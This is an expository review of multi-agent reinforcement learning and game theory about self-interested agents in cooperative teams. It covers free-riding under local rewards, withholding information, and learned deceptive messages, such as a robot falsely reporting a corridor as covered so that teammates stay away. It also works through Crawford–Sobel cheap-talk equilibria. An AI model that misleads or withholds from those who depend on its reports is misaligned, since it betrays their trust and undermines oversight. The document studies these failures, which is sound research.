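# Self-interested agents in cooperative teams that learn to communicate: free-riding and deception under local rewards

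## Rewards, messages and mixed teams

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives a numerical reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase that reward. Researchers often give all the agents a common reward and a channel for messages, whose meanings develop during training. In a mixed team, some agents work for the group and at least one works only for itself, but all of them use the same channel.

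In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) simulated a team of six robots that have to cover a floor. The floor is a grid of 24 by 24 cells, with obstacles filling 40 per cent of it. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. It sees only its immediate surroundings and keeps a record of the cells it has covered itself. It can send messages to robots within a fixed distance, and these relay what they receive, so information can cross the floor in several hops. A robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it enters a cell that no robot has visited before. Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained the team to increase its members' combined reward, then replaced one robot with another that learned to increase only its own.

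The floor has about 346 free cells, so the whole team can earn at most about 346 units of reward in one run. The total is the same whichever robot collects a unit, but the self-interested robot's own score suffers when a teammate reaches a cell first, because it can then earn nothing there. This is resource contention, where a reward that one agent takes is no longer available to another. An accurate report of covered cells saves teammates a wasted trip, but under contention the robot can also gain from falsely reporting that a corridor is finished, which keeps teammates out and leaves the corridor to the sender. Researchers call a conflict between an agent's own score and the best result for the whole system a social dilemma. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) uses the term for self-interested agents in decentralised environments.

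### The formal setting

The usual model is the partially observable stochastic game, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out as part of a dictionary between game theory and reinforcement learning. At any moment the world is in some state, which for the robots consists of their positions, the layout of the obstacles and the set of cells already covered. Each agent receives an observation that reveals part of the state. All the agents then act at the same time, the state and their joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent i receives its own reward rᵢ. Agent i's return is the sum rᵢ(0) + γrᵢ(1) + γ²rᵢ(2) + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

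An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed so far into a probability for each available action. With communication, the policy also takes in the messages the agent has received, and it outputs a message along with an action. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treated the message as a second kind of action that other agents observe but that has "no direct impact on the environment or reward", so it can change the environment only by changing what a listener does.

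A small problem from Garrido-Merchán's monograph illustrates how much messages can help. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is correct 80 per cent of the time. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, and −20 if they split up. Without a channel, the best they can do is ignore their signals and always enter the same door, for an expected score of 0, because following the signals would separate them 32 per cent of the time. A planner who saw both signals would score 6 on average. If the penalty for splitting up is only 2, each rescuer can follow its own signal for an expected 5.36, so a channel could add at most 0.64.

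An agent receives a local reward for its own results, such as one unit per newly covered cell. The team reward is the sum or average of all the agents' local rewards. If every agent receives the team reward, some joint policy is best for all of them, and the problem is to find it. If their rewards differ, there is generally no such policy, so game theorists look for equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent could raise its own return by changing its policy alone.

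These agents commonly learn by a policy gradient. The algorithm runs many episodes and computes the advantage, A, of each action, which is the return that followed the action minus the predicted return. It then adjusts the network's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. The parameters move in the direction of the average of ∇ log π(a | z) · A, where π(a | z) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after observation z.

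This procedure can train both cooperative and self-interested agents, with only one factor changed. For the cooperative robots, Blumenkamp and Prorok multiply by the sum of all the agents' advantages, which moves the parameters towards a higher team reward. For the self-interested robot, they multiply by that robot's advantage alone. Words such as "motive", "interest" and "lie" are shorthand for this arithmetic, so an agent has a motive to send a message if sending it raises the return it is trained to increase.

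An agent's learning problem also depends on which of its teammates are still learning. When every agent but one has a fixed policy, the fixed agents form a frozen team and the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Garrido-Merchán shows that the frozen teammates are part of the learner's environment, and that its optimal policy is a best response to their policies. Those policies may include acting on whatever messages arrive. If all the agents learn at once, each agent's problem shifts as the others change, and the guarantees of single-agent learning no longer apply.

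### Discrete and differentiable channels

A message can be a symbol from a fixed alphabet, a string of such symbols, or a list of real numbers. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in their survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, how this choice changes what a sender can learn from. With discrete symbols, the only feedback is reward. The sender emits a symbol, the listener acts, and the algorithm makes that symbol more or less likely in that situation depending on the reward. Each agent treats the other as part of its environment and has no access to the other's internal states.

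A differentiable channel carries messages made of continuous numbers, so training gradients can pass through it from one agent's actions to another agent's messages. An influential example is differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), developed by Foerster and colleagues. During training, the output of the sender's network feeds directly into the listener's network. When the listener's estimate of an action's value is wrong, the algorithm traces the error back through the listener and the channel to the sender, and computes whether each number in the message should have been higher or lower to reduce the error. A sender of discrete symbols would learn only how much reward followed the symbol it chose.

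The direct link exists only during training, when the channel adds random noise to each number and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. After training, the channel sends a 1 if the number is above zero and a 0 otherwise, so the finished agents exchange bits. Language-model agents now have a counterpart to the continuous messages used in training. *Beyond tokens*, a 2026 survey, covers systems in which language models pass each other internal vectors. It distinguishes these systems from the older learned channels because they reuse representations that the models already have.

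Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents connected by a continuous channel as a single large network. This causes no problem when all the agents share one reward, and *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) notes that researchers evaluated DIAL and other early methods in fully cooperative environments. In a mixed team, what the sender learns depends on whose reward the gradient comes from. DIAL passes the listener's error back to the sender, so the sender learns to send messages that help the listener. The update for Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested robot also runs through the listeners' actions, but it is multiplied by the robot's own advantage, so the robot learns to send messages that make its teammates act to its benefit.

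### Cheap talk and shared rewards

Economists call messages of this kind cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". A robot gives up no reward by reporting a corridor as finished. It can announce a left turn and then go right. A teammate that cannot see the corridor cannot check the report before acting on it. For a learned channel, Garrido-Merchán interprets "costless" in practice to mean that no term of the reward function takes the message as an input. A differentiable channel meets this condition, since the gradient can reach the sender only through the listener's behaviour. A channel with a budget of transmissions does not, because every message uses up something the agent could have used elsewhere.

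A speaker can have a reason to tell the truth even when talk has no direct effect on payoffs. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that people respond to talk, and their responses do affect payoffs. A misinformed listener makes a mistake, and if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's, the mistake hurts the speaker as well.

In any task with a shared reward, a message that leads the listener to a worse action reduces the sender's reward by exactly as much as the listener's. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, each equally likely, and a receiver who cannot see the state must choose the matching action. Both earn 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A channel with two symbols raises the average reward from 0.5 to 1. A sender that then used the wrong symbol would cut both rewards from 1 to 0.

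A shared reward does not determine which symbol stands for which state, because a code with the symbols swapped works equally well. A learned symbol therefore means only what its listeners have learned to do with it. To tell whether a sender is misleading anyone, an observer has to know how the listeners usually interpret the symbol.

### Four outcomes that look alike

When a team with a channel performs badly, four different things may have gone wrong, and only some of them involve a false message.

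An agent free-rides when it takes a share of a joint benefit without doing a share of the work that produces it. Suppose the six robots split the team's earnings equally, but each had its own battery use deducted from its share. A robot that parked in a corner while the others covered the floor would be free-riding, even if every message it sent was true.

An agent withholds information when it knows something useful to a teammate and does not share it. The *Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* describes architectures that contain a gate, a mechanism by which an agent decides whether to communicate at all. Designers add gates for other purposes, but a self-interested agent can easily use one to stay silent. Farrell and Rabin give a case in which someone benefits from staying silent. Sally, who is looking for work, knows which of two tasks is efficient, and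 the company that may hire her does not. If she tells the company, it hires her for that task at a lower salary, which is worth 2 to her and 5 to the company. If she doesn't tell and the company hires her as a manager who picks the task, the outcome is worth 3 to each. The company is then worse off by 2, although Sally has not lied.

Free-riding and withholding are hard to tell apart when information takes effort to obtain, because an agent that reports nothing may never have looked. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a game in which an agent gives up some of its own payoff to find something out for another agent. The study separately measures whether the agent acquired the information, whether it passed the information on, whether the other agent used it, and how well the team did.

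Deception is sending a message that gives the listener a false belief from which the sender benefits. A robot with a faulty sensor may mislead its teammates without deceiving them, since the error does not increase its own return. This working definition excludes silence, though silence can also leave a listener with a false belief.

Finally, a team may never learn a protocol, even when all its members share a reward. Foerster and colleagues explain that a useful message is rewarded only if the listener interprets it correctly and acts on it; otherwise, training discourages the sender from using it. Random exploration seldom produces the right message and the right response together. The result can be babbling, in which messages carry no information and listeners ignore them. Farrell and Rabin point out that babbling is always an equilibrium, because a sender gains nothing by informing a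 listener who ignores messages, and a listener gains nothing by attending to messages without information. A training run that ends without communication may therefore have converged to a poor equilibrium.

Switching the channel off and watching the score does not separate these cases. Lazaridou and Baroni caution that even a drop in the score is weak evidence of communication, because the channel's extra network capacity may have helped the agents learn even if they communicated nothing. They recommend measuring positive signalling, the extent to which messages reflect what the sender sees or does, and positive listening, the extent to which messages change what the receiver does. Deception requires listening, because a lie has no effect on an agent that ignores the channel. Withholding and babbling can both show up as an absence of signalling, and distinguishing them requires knowing whether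 being informative would have raised or lowered the sender's reward.

### Self-interest and hostility

An agent can do all of this even if its objective doesn't include harming others. A self-interested agent's objective contains only its own reward, so its teammates' losses count neither for nor against an action. An attacker, by contrast, is rewarded for the team's losses. In the simplest case, its reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed, which makes the contest a zero-sum game.

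Blumenkamp and Prorok use the term adversarial communication for learned messages whose effect is to benefit the sender by misdirecting its teammates, and they stress that the sender need not be designed or trained to do harm.

The two objectives favour different behaviour when the robots are not competing for the same cells. If no teammate could reach the self-interested robot's cells, a false report would gain it nothing, so training would not encourage one. An attacker would still benefit from sending teammates on wasted trips. It might also leave cells uncovered to block a doorway, which a robot scored on the cells it covers would have no reason to do. The self-interested robot may even benefit from telling the truth. An accurate message that it has already covered the nearest corridor sends its teammates elsewhere, which helps it only if they do not head for the cells it wants next.

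## How local rewards make free-riding pay

An agent with a local reward can hurt its team by free-riding on shared work, even if it sends no messages. Economists study free-riding with the public goods game, in which each player decides whether to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone, including players who paid nothing. Some versions let players send messages, but the basic game does not, so it shows the effect of the rewards alone.

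### The public goods game

*Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which each of n players starts with c coins and either puts them all into a shared fund or keeps them all. The game multiplies the fund by a factor f and divides the result equally among all players, whether or not they contributed.

Suppose that m of the other players contribute. A player who also contributes receives fc(m + 1)/n, and a player who withholds receives fcm/n + c. Contributing therefore changes the player's payoff by

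c(f/n − 1),

which does not depend on m. Each coin in the fund returns f/n coins to the player who paid it in, and f coins to the group as a whole.

If f is below 1, the fund shrinks contributions, so keeping the coins is best for both the player and the group. If f is between 1 and n, the group gains f − 1 on every coin contributed, but the contributor loses 1 − f/n. A self-interested player then keeps its coins no matter what the others do, even though everyone would be better off if all contributed. If f is above n, a player gets back more than one coin for each coin it contributes, so a self-interested player contributes too. If f equals n, contributing doesn't change a player's own payoff, so the player is indifferent. For example, with two players, four coins each and f = 2, a player gets 8 if the other contributes and 4 if the other does not, whether or not it contributes itself.

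Suppose six players have 4 coins each and f = 3. If all of them contribute, the fund grows from 24 to 72 and each player gets 12. If one withholds its coins, the fund pays out 60, or 10 each, and that player ends up with 14 because it also kept its own 4. If nobody contributes, each player is left with 4.

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
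| 6 | 12 | – | 72 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 64 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 48 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 32 |
| 0 | – | 4 | 24 |

When a player switches to withholding, it gains 2 and each of the other five players loses 2, so the team loses 8 overall. The gain is the same in every row of the table. A self-interested agent therefore doesn't need to predict its teammates' behaviour, and a learning algorithm gets an equally strong signal to withhold whether the team is generous or selfish.

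In a mixed team, the cooperative agents keep contributing because each contribution still adds 8 to the team's total. If one agent in a team of six is self-interested, it gets 14 while the five cooperative agents get 10 each. The cooperative agents remain better off than if nobody contributed until only two contributors are left, who get 4 each.

### Mixing own and team rewards

A designer might try to fix this by making each agent care partly about the team. Let an agent's objective put weight w on the average reward of all n agents and 1 − w on its own reward. Paying in one coin changes its own reward by f/n − 1 and the average reward by (f − 1)/n, so contributing raises the objective when

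(1 − w)(f/n − 1) + w(f − 1)/n > 0.

Multiplying by n and collecting terms gives f − n + w(n − 1) > 0, or

w > (n − f)/(n − 1).

For the six players, the threshold is 3/5, or 0.6. An agent with w = 0.5 gives the team half the weight in its objective, but when the others contribute, it still scores 12.33 by withholding and 12 by contributing. With w = 0.7, the score for withholding falls to 11.67, so the agent contributes.

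Partial sharing of this kind has no effect below the threshold and its full effect above it. A designer who raised w from 0 to 0.5 and saw no change in behaviour might wrongly conclude that sharing rewards doesn't work. The threshold applies to each agent separately, so having fully cooperative teammates does not lower the weight an agent needs.

Larger teams can need much more sharing. If f stays at 3, the threshold is about 0.82 for 12 agents and 0.98 for 100, because each agent in a larger team receives a smaller part of what its coin produces. If f grows with the team so that f/n stays at one half, the threshold falls towards 0.5. The effect of team size therefore depends on whether a contribution becomes more valuable when more agents can use it.

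*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) measures the same thing on a different scale. It adds a fraction α of the total welfare to every player's payoff and defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest α at which some socially optimal outcome becomes an equilibrium. The six-player game has a selfishness level of 0.25. This matches w = 0.6, where the mixed objective is 0.4 times the agent's own reward plus 0.1 times the total, because 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

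### Information as a public good

Information can work like coins in the fund, since one agent gives something up to obtain it and others benefit. Suppose one of the six robots can spend a step looking into a corridor, giving up the 1 unit of reward it would have earned by covering a cell. The robot is heading elsewhere and has no use for what it finds, but a report would save each of its five teammates some wasted movement, worth 0.5 each. Scouting and reporting would together lose the robot 1 and gain its teammates 2.5, a net gain of 1.5 for the team.

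Under a local reward, the robot loses 1 by scouting and gains nothing in return, so training discourages scouting. If the robot already knows what is in the corridor, its reward is the same whether it reports or stays silent, because messages are neither penalized nor rewarded. The advantage of an informative message is therefore zero on average, and the policy gradient doesn't consistently make such messages more likely.

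Mixing in the team reward fixes these two failures, but at very different weights. Any weight w above zero makes reporting worthwhile, since a report raises the average reward by 2.5/6 without lowering the robot's own. Scouting and reporting together lower the robot's own reward by 1 and raise the average by 0.25, so scouting is worthwhile only if w exceeds 0.8. At weights between 0 and 0.8, the robot shares what it already knows but doesn't look for new information. A test that gives an agent a fact and checks whether the agent shares it would miss the failure to scout. If sending a report lowered the robot's own reward by 0.2, for example because the channel had a limited budget, a robot that already had the information would need a weight above about 0.34 to share it.

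A self-interested robot collects information that it can use itself. If knowing the corridor's contents were worth 1.2 to it, it would scout for its own sake, and its teammates could benefit with no further loss to it. When robots compete for resources, however, the scout may lose a cell by reporting truthfully, and staying silent then earns it more reward.

The value of effort also depends on information, because effort achieves little if it goes to the wrong place. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) illustrates this with professional cycling, where most riders on a team work to help one teammate win. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his team's management had riders support a contender for the overall title on a day when the contender was unwell and Cavendish was strong. A contender who admits he is unwell may lose his helpers, so a team that relies on such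 reports has to make both honesty and effort worthwhile.

### Moral hazard in teams

The public goods game gives everyone an equal share, which leaves open whether a different division could make everyone work. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that under fairly general conditions no division can. Moral hazard is the problem that arises when people choose how hard to work and nobody else can see their choice.

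Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof that no sharing rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium if the payments must always add up to exactly the team's output. The team has more than one agent, and each agent chooses an effort level. Output rises with every agent's effort, at a constant or diminishing rate. Each agent values its payment minus the cost of its own effort, and this cost rises with effort at a constant or increasing rate. Nobody observes individual effort, so a sharing rule can base each agent's payment only on total output. Efficient effort is the combination of effort levels that maximises output minus everyone's effort costs, and the theorem assumes that it requires some work from every agent.

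Suppose six agents produce output equal to the sum of their efforts, and an effort of a costs an agent a²/2. Each unit of effort adds 1 to output, and the marginal cost of effort is a, so the efficient effort is 1 each. The team then produces 6 at a total cost of 3, for a surplus of 3. Under equal shares, an agent receives only a sixth of what it adds, so it chooses an effort of 1/6. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to about 0.92. The robot that parks in a corner to save its battery faces the same incentive.

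Unequal shares don't solve the problem. An agent works efficiently only if its reward rises by 1 when its effort raises output by 1. For all six agents to work efficiently, each extra unit of output would have to provide 6 units of reward, but it provides only 1.

Border's proof also rules out rules with sudden jumps, such as a fine when output falls below a target. Suppose output falls by a small amount ε. Any of the agents could have caused the fall by working slightly less, and the rule cannot single out the one that did. To deter each agent, the rule must cut that agent's pay by at least the effort cost the agent would save. At the efficient point, each agent would save about ε, because the last unit of output takes exactly one unit of effort cost to produce. With n agents, the rule would therefore have to cut total pay by about nε. But payments have to add up to output, so total pay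 can fall only by ε.

The solution is to let payments add up to less than output. In the example, each agent could receive 0.75 if output reaches 6 and nothing otherwise. Working costs 0.5, so an agent whose teammates all work gains 0.25 by working and nothing by shirking. The agents receive 4.5 in total, and the remaining 1.5 goes to someone outside the team. Holmstrom saw this as an advantage of firms with outside owners over partnerships that distribute all their output among the partners. The scheme is fragile, though, because it is also an equilibrium for nobody to work. If five agents do nothing, the sixth would have to produce all 6 units by itself to be paid.

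Later economists found exceptions by changing the assumptions. *Joint Production in Teams* allows several separate measures of output. Its compensation scheme generically achieves efficiency with a balanced budget if the total number of effort dimensions, divided by one less than the number of agents, is smaller than the number of output measures. For six agents with one kind of effort each, the ratio is 1.2, so the condition requires at least two measures. A single measure fails the condition for a team of any size. *How to share it out* (2017) combines hidden effort with a team leader's private information, and derives a profit-sharing rule that makes the leader communicate and everyone then work efficiently. The rule distributes the entire output, but it requires some statistic of the members' efforts. In both exceptions, the designer observes more than a single total. Rasmusen (1987)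 found that the theorem need not hold for risk-averse agents, but this helps little with standard reinforcement learners, which maximise expected return and are therefore indifferent to risk in the reward itself.

Holmstrom's budget constraint often doesn't apply to training in simulation. A reward is a number that the designer computes, so the algorithm can credit each of the six agents with the team's full output. Each agent then weighs everything it adds to that output against its own cost, and chooses an effort of 1. The constraint does apply if the agents have to divide something real, such as income that belongs to their different owners.

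Reward mixing also has a smoother effect here than in the public goods game. If each agent in the example receives an equal share of output and puts weight w on the team's average reward, which includes everyone's effort costs, and the rest on its own reward, its best effort is 1/(6 − 5w). That effort is one third at w = 0.6 and two thirds at w = 0.9. Raising w always helps in this case, but most of the improvement comes when w is close to 1.

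### Learning to defect over time

In these models, withholding is a single decision, but an agent in a simulated world has to learn to withhold or contribute through long sequences of movements and may never discover the strategy that theory predicts. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to study this.

The standard description of a two-player dilemma uses four payoffs: R if both cooperate, P if both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. In a social dilemma, R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and players have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The public goods game with two players, 4 coins each and f = 1.5 has R = 6, P = 4, T = 7 and S = 3, so both reasons are present and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

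For games that extend over time, Leibo and colleagues sorted whole policies into cooperative and defecting groups according to some measure of behaviour. They then played the policies against each other and used the average results as the four payoffs. A game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs meet the same conditions.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, which grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a set time. Firing earns no reward itself, so the shooter benefits only by having more apples left to collect. Each agent learned independently with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often when apples were scarce or hits removed a rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful. In most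 settings that met the conditions for a dilemma, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma.

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey. If both are close to the prey when it is caught, both receive a reward, which is higher than the reward for a lone capture. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for joint captures was larger or when they could be farther from the prey and still be rewarded.

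In both games, agents also defected more when they gave more weight to future rewards. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering this is because removing a rival brings rewards only later. Larger neural networks increased defection in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, but reduced it in Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Greater capability therefore helped agents learn the more complicated strategy in each game, and the four payoffs alone would not have predicted the difference between the games.

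Defection in Gathering is aggression, not free-riding. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a game closer to the public goods problem, in which leaving an apple unpicked benefits the group. An apple grows back with probability 0.1 per step if more than four others remain nearby, 0.01 if only one or two remain, and never if the area is bare. An agent that picks an apple keeps the whole reward, but the slower regrowth affects everyone who harvests there.

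A single agent on a small map learned to harvest apples sustainably, because taking too many reduced only its own later harvest, but groups of independent deep Q-learners did not. For about the first 900 training episodes, apples remained plentiful, mainly because the agents were still poor at collecting them. The agents then became good enough to strip the map about halfway through an episode. At the low point, despite their greater skill, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

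From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, and eventually it slightly exceeded its original level. The agents had learned to make increasing use of a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps, so fewer were harvesting at any one time, but they had not learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the learned behaviour was much less sustainable. In another experiment only one of twelve agents could fire, and it took over a territory, kept the others out and maintained a healthy stock there. It earned more than the other agents, which generally exhausted the rest of the map.

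Perolat and colleagues summarised the incentives in a Schelling diagram, which plots the average return from each of two choices against the number of players who make one of them. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam, whatever the others chose. The only equilibrium was for all twelve to use it, but the average return was highest when only five did.

These experiments contain no messages and no cooperative agents, so they show how local rewards can damage a whole population but provide little evidence about a single self-interested member of a team. The basic problem persists with newer algorithms. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) describe mutual defection as a frequent result of independent learning. They note that modern training methods make learning more stable but continue to optimise each agent's own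 return. Much of the recent work they survey instead lets agents reward or penalise each other.

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a suite of sequential social dilemmas that runs much faster than earlier ones, and used Schelling diagrams to check that each environment contains a dilemma. Researchers have also found ways to improve the outcome without changing the rewards. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) gives agents that share a limited resource the same arbitrary signal. The signal contains no information about the resource, but agents can use it to learn conventions about who harvests when, such as taking turns.

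Learning agents also do not always defect when theory predicts they will. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained a pool of ten agents on two-player public goods games with many values of f. At f = 1.5, agents that stored a separate value for each situation learned to withhold, as predicted, but agents with deep Q-networks contributed 78 per cent of the time. Orzan and colleagues suggest that this may be because deep Q-learning does not guarantee convergence to an equilibrium, or because training included more games in which contributing was the best choice and the agents kept contributing in other games.

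When Orzan and colleagues added noise to the agents' observations of f, the contribution rate fell to 16 per cent at f = 1.5. At f = 3.5, where contributing is best for both the individual and the group, it fell from 98 to 40 per cent. An agent that fails to contribute may therefore be uncertain about which game it is in, so a low contribution rate alone does not show that local rewards have made free-riding advantageous.

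## When a self-interested sender can be believed

A self-interested agent may have a reason to mislead its teammates, but they can still learn something from its messages if its interests partly match theirs. Game theory gives a way to calculate how much. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, did this for one sender and one listener who both know exactly how their interests differ. Economists usually call the result the Crawford–Sobel model.

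### A sender with a known bias

Suppose a scout robot knows what fraction x of a distant room is still uncovered, and a teammate has to choose how much effort y to spend there. As far as the teammate knows, every x between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The teammate wants its effort to match the work left, and it loses (y − x)². The scout loses (y − x − b)², so it prefers an effort of x + b. The bias b is positive because a teammate busy in the room is not competing for cells the scout wants elsewhere. Messages are cheap talk, and both robots know b.

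Exact, truthful reports cannot be an equilibrium. If the teammate acted on them literally, the scout would do better by reporting x + b. A teammate that expected this would subtract b, the scout would then add another b, and so on. Reports can still be informative, however. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument assumes a report has to convey an exact number. If the teammate distinguishes only a few broad ranges, the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to benefit the scout.

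Suppose, then, that cut points t₁, t₂, … divide the line from 0 to 1 into N intervals, and the scout reports only which interval contains x. The teammate's best response is the midpoint of that interval, which minimises its average squared loss. The scout prefers whichever midpoint is closer to x + b. At a cut point tᵢ it must be indifferent between the intervals on either side, because otherwise it would misreport some states close to the cut. Its ideal effort at the cut, tᵢ + b, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

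tᵢ + b = ½ [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b,

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length d, the N intervals together have length Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since d has to be positive, an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three intervals. The lowest has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and the next two have lengths 1/3 and 8/15. The cuts are therefore at 2/15 and 7/15, and the teammate responds to the three messages with efforts of 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15. For example, if x is 0.1, the scout wants an effort of 0.15. The truthful message produces an effort of about 0.07, and the next message up produces 0.3, which is further from 0.15, so the scout tells the truth.

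| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Listener's expected loss | Reduction compared with no communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 | 0% |

With a moderate conflict of interest, a listener therefore still gets much of the benefit of communication, although the messages become vague. They are vaguest at the high end, where the scout is always tempted to exaggerate. At b = 1/20, the highest message covers more than half of all possible states and the lowest covers less than a seventh.

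The bias also hurts the scout. Its expected loss is the teammate's loss plus b², or 0.0184 with three intervals. If the teammate always knew x exactly, the scout would lose only b², or 0.0025. The scout would therefore benefit from committing to report x exactly, but a promise to do so would be cheap talk.

The interval pattern also holds without the uniform distribution or squared losses. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, states the general result for smooth preferences in which both players want a higher action in a higher state and the sender always wants a higher action than the listener does. The number of different actions that messages can produce in equilibrium then has a maximum, and an equilibrium exists for every number from 1 up to that maximum. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements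 in the original proof and supplied a correct one, but the theorem itself was right.

### Babbling

A single interval always satisfies the condition because it makes the left-hand side zero. The teammate then chooses an effort of 0.5 whatever message it receives. This babbling equilibrium exists even when b is zero and the robots have identical interests.

At b = 1/20 there are three equilibria, with one, two and three intervals. The teammate's expected losses are 0.0833, 0.0233 and 0.0159, and the scout's are each 0.0025 higher. Both robots would prefer three intervals, but in all three equilibria each is responding optimally to the other.

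One argument for the most informative equilibrium uses a condition described in Sobel's survey, that a sender in the lowest state must do at least as well in equilibrium as it would if the listener knew the state. When x = 0, the room is finished and the scout wants an effort of 0.05. If the scout could convince the teammate that the room was finished, the teammate's effort would be 0, which is 0.05 from the scout's ideal. The effort is 0.45 from the ideal under babbling and 0.15 from it in the two-interval equilibrium, so in both cases the scout would rather reveal the state. In the three-interval equilibrium the effort is only about 0.017 from the ideal, so this is the only equilibrium that meets the condition.

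The argument assumes that the scout has a message the teammate would understand as "the room is finished". Farrell and Rabin consider this assumption reasonable for people, who start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin also call babbling absurd when speakers share a language and have no reason to lie. Agents that develop a code during training have no usual meanings to start from, so babbling is a more realistic outcome for them. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) notes that a list of equilibria shows only which outcomes are possible and doesn't predict where training will end.

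For some conflicts, such as a bias of 1/4 or more in the scout's problem, babbling is the only equilibrium. Babbling is also the only equilibrium when the sender ranks the listener's actions in the same order whatever the state, because the sender will always choose the message that leads to its favourite action. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Sally wants a demanding, well-paid job whether or not she has the ability for it, so her claim to have high ability gives the employer no information. Similarly, a robot that wants a corridor to itself has no reason ever to report that the corridor still needs covering.

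### Promises to contribute

A sender can also talk about its own plans. Such messages are harder to trust than a report about a room, because the sender still has to decide whether to carry the plans out. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests. A message is self-committing if a sender that expects to be believed wants to do what it announced. It is self-signalling if only a sender that intends to do what it announced wants to be believed.

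In the six-player public goods game, played once, "I will contribute" fails both tests. A player that makes this promise still gains 2 by withholding, so the promise gives it no reason to contribute. Each contribution by another player is worth 2 to the speaker, whether or not the speaker contributes. A player that plans to withhold therefore has as much reason to make the promise as one that plans to keep it, so the promise does not help a listener tell them apart.

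In this game, even a believable promise would not change what the listener does, because a promise can influence a listener only if the listener's best action depends on what the speaker will do. A self-interested listener withholds its contribution no matter what it expects the speaker to do, and a cooperative listener contributes regardless.

In the stag hunt, which Farrell and Rabin take from Robert Aumann, a message can be self-committing without being self-signalling. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by joining in. It is not self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to believe it, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that the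 message should have no effect. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that talk would help a good deal. Even so, the listener gains from hunting stag only if she thinks the probability that the speaker will do so is above 7/8.

Some announcements pass both tests even between self-interested agents. Suppose two robots can each enter one of two corridors, with 10 uncovered cells on the left and 6 on the right, and they split the cells if they choose the same one. A robot that hears "I am going left" gets 6 cells by going right and only 5 by following, so it goes right. The speaker then does best by going left as announced. If the speaker planned to go right instead, it would do better with its teammate on the left, so it would have no reason to make an announcement that sends its teammate right.

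The difficulty is that both robots want to make the announcement. Farrell and Rabin compare conflicting announcements to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way on a pavement. They cite a result by Rabin that if the players can talk for long enough, then in every plausible equilibrium each player expects at least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium. In this example, that is 6 cells.

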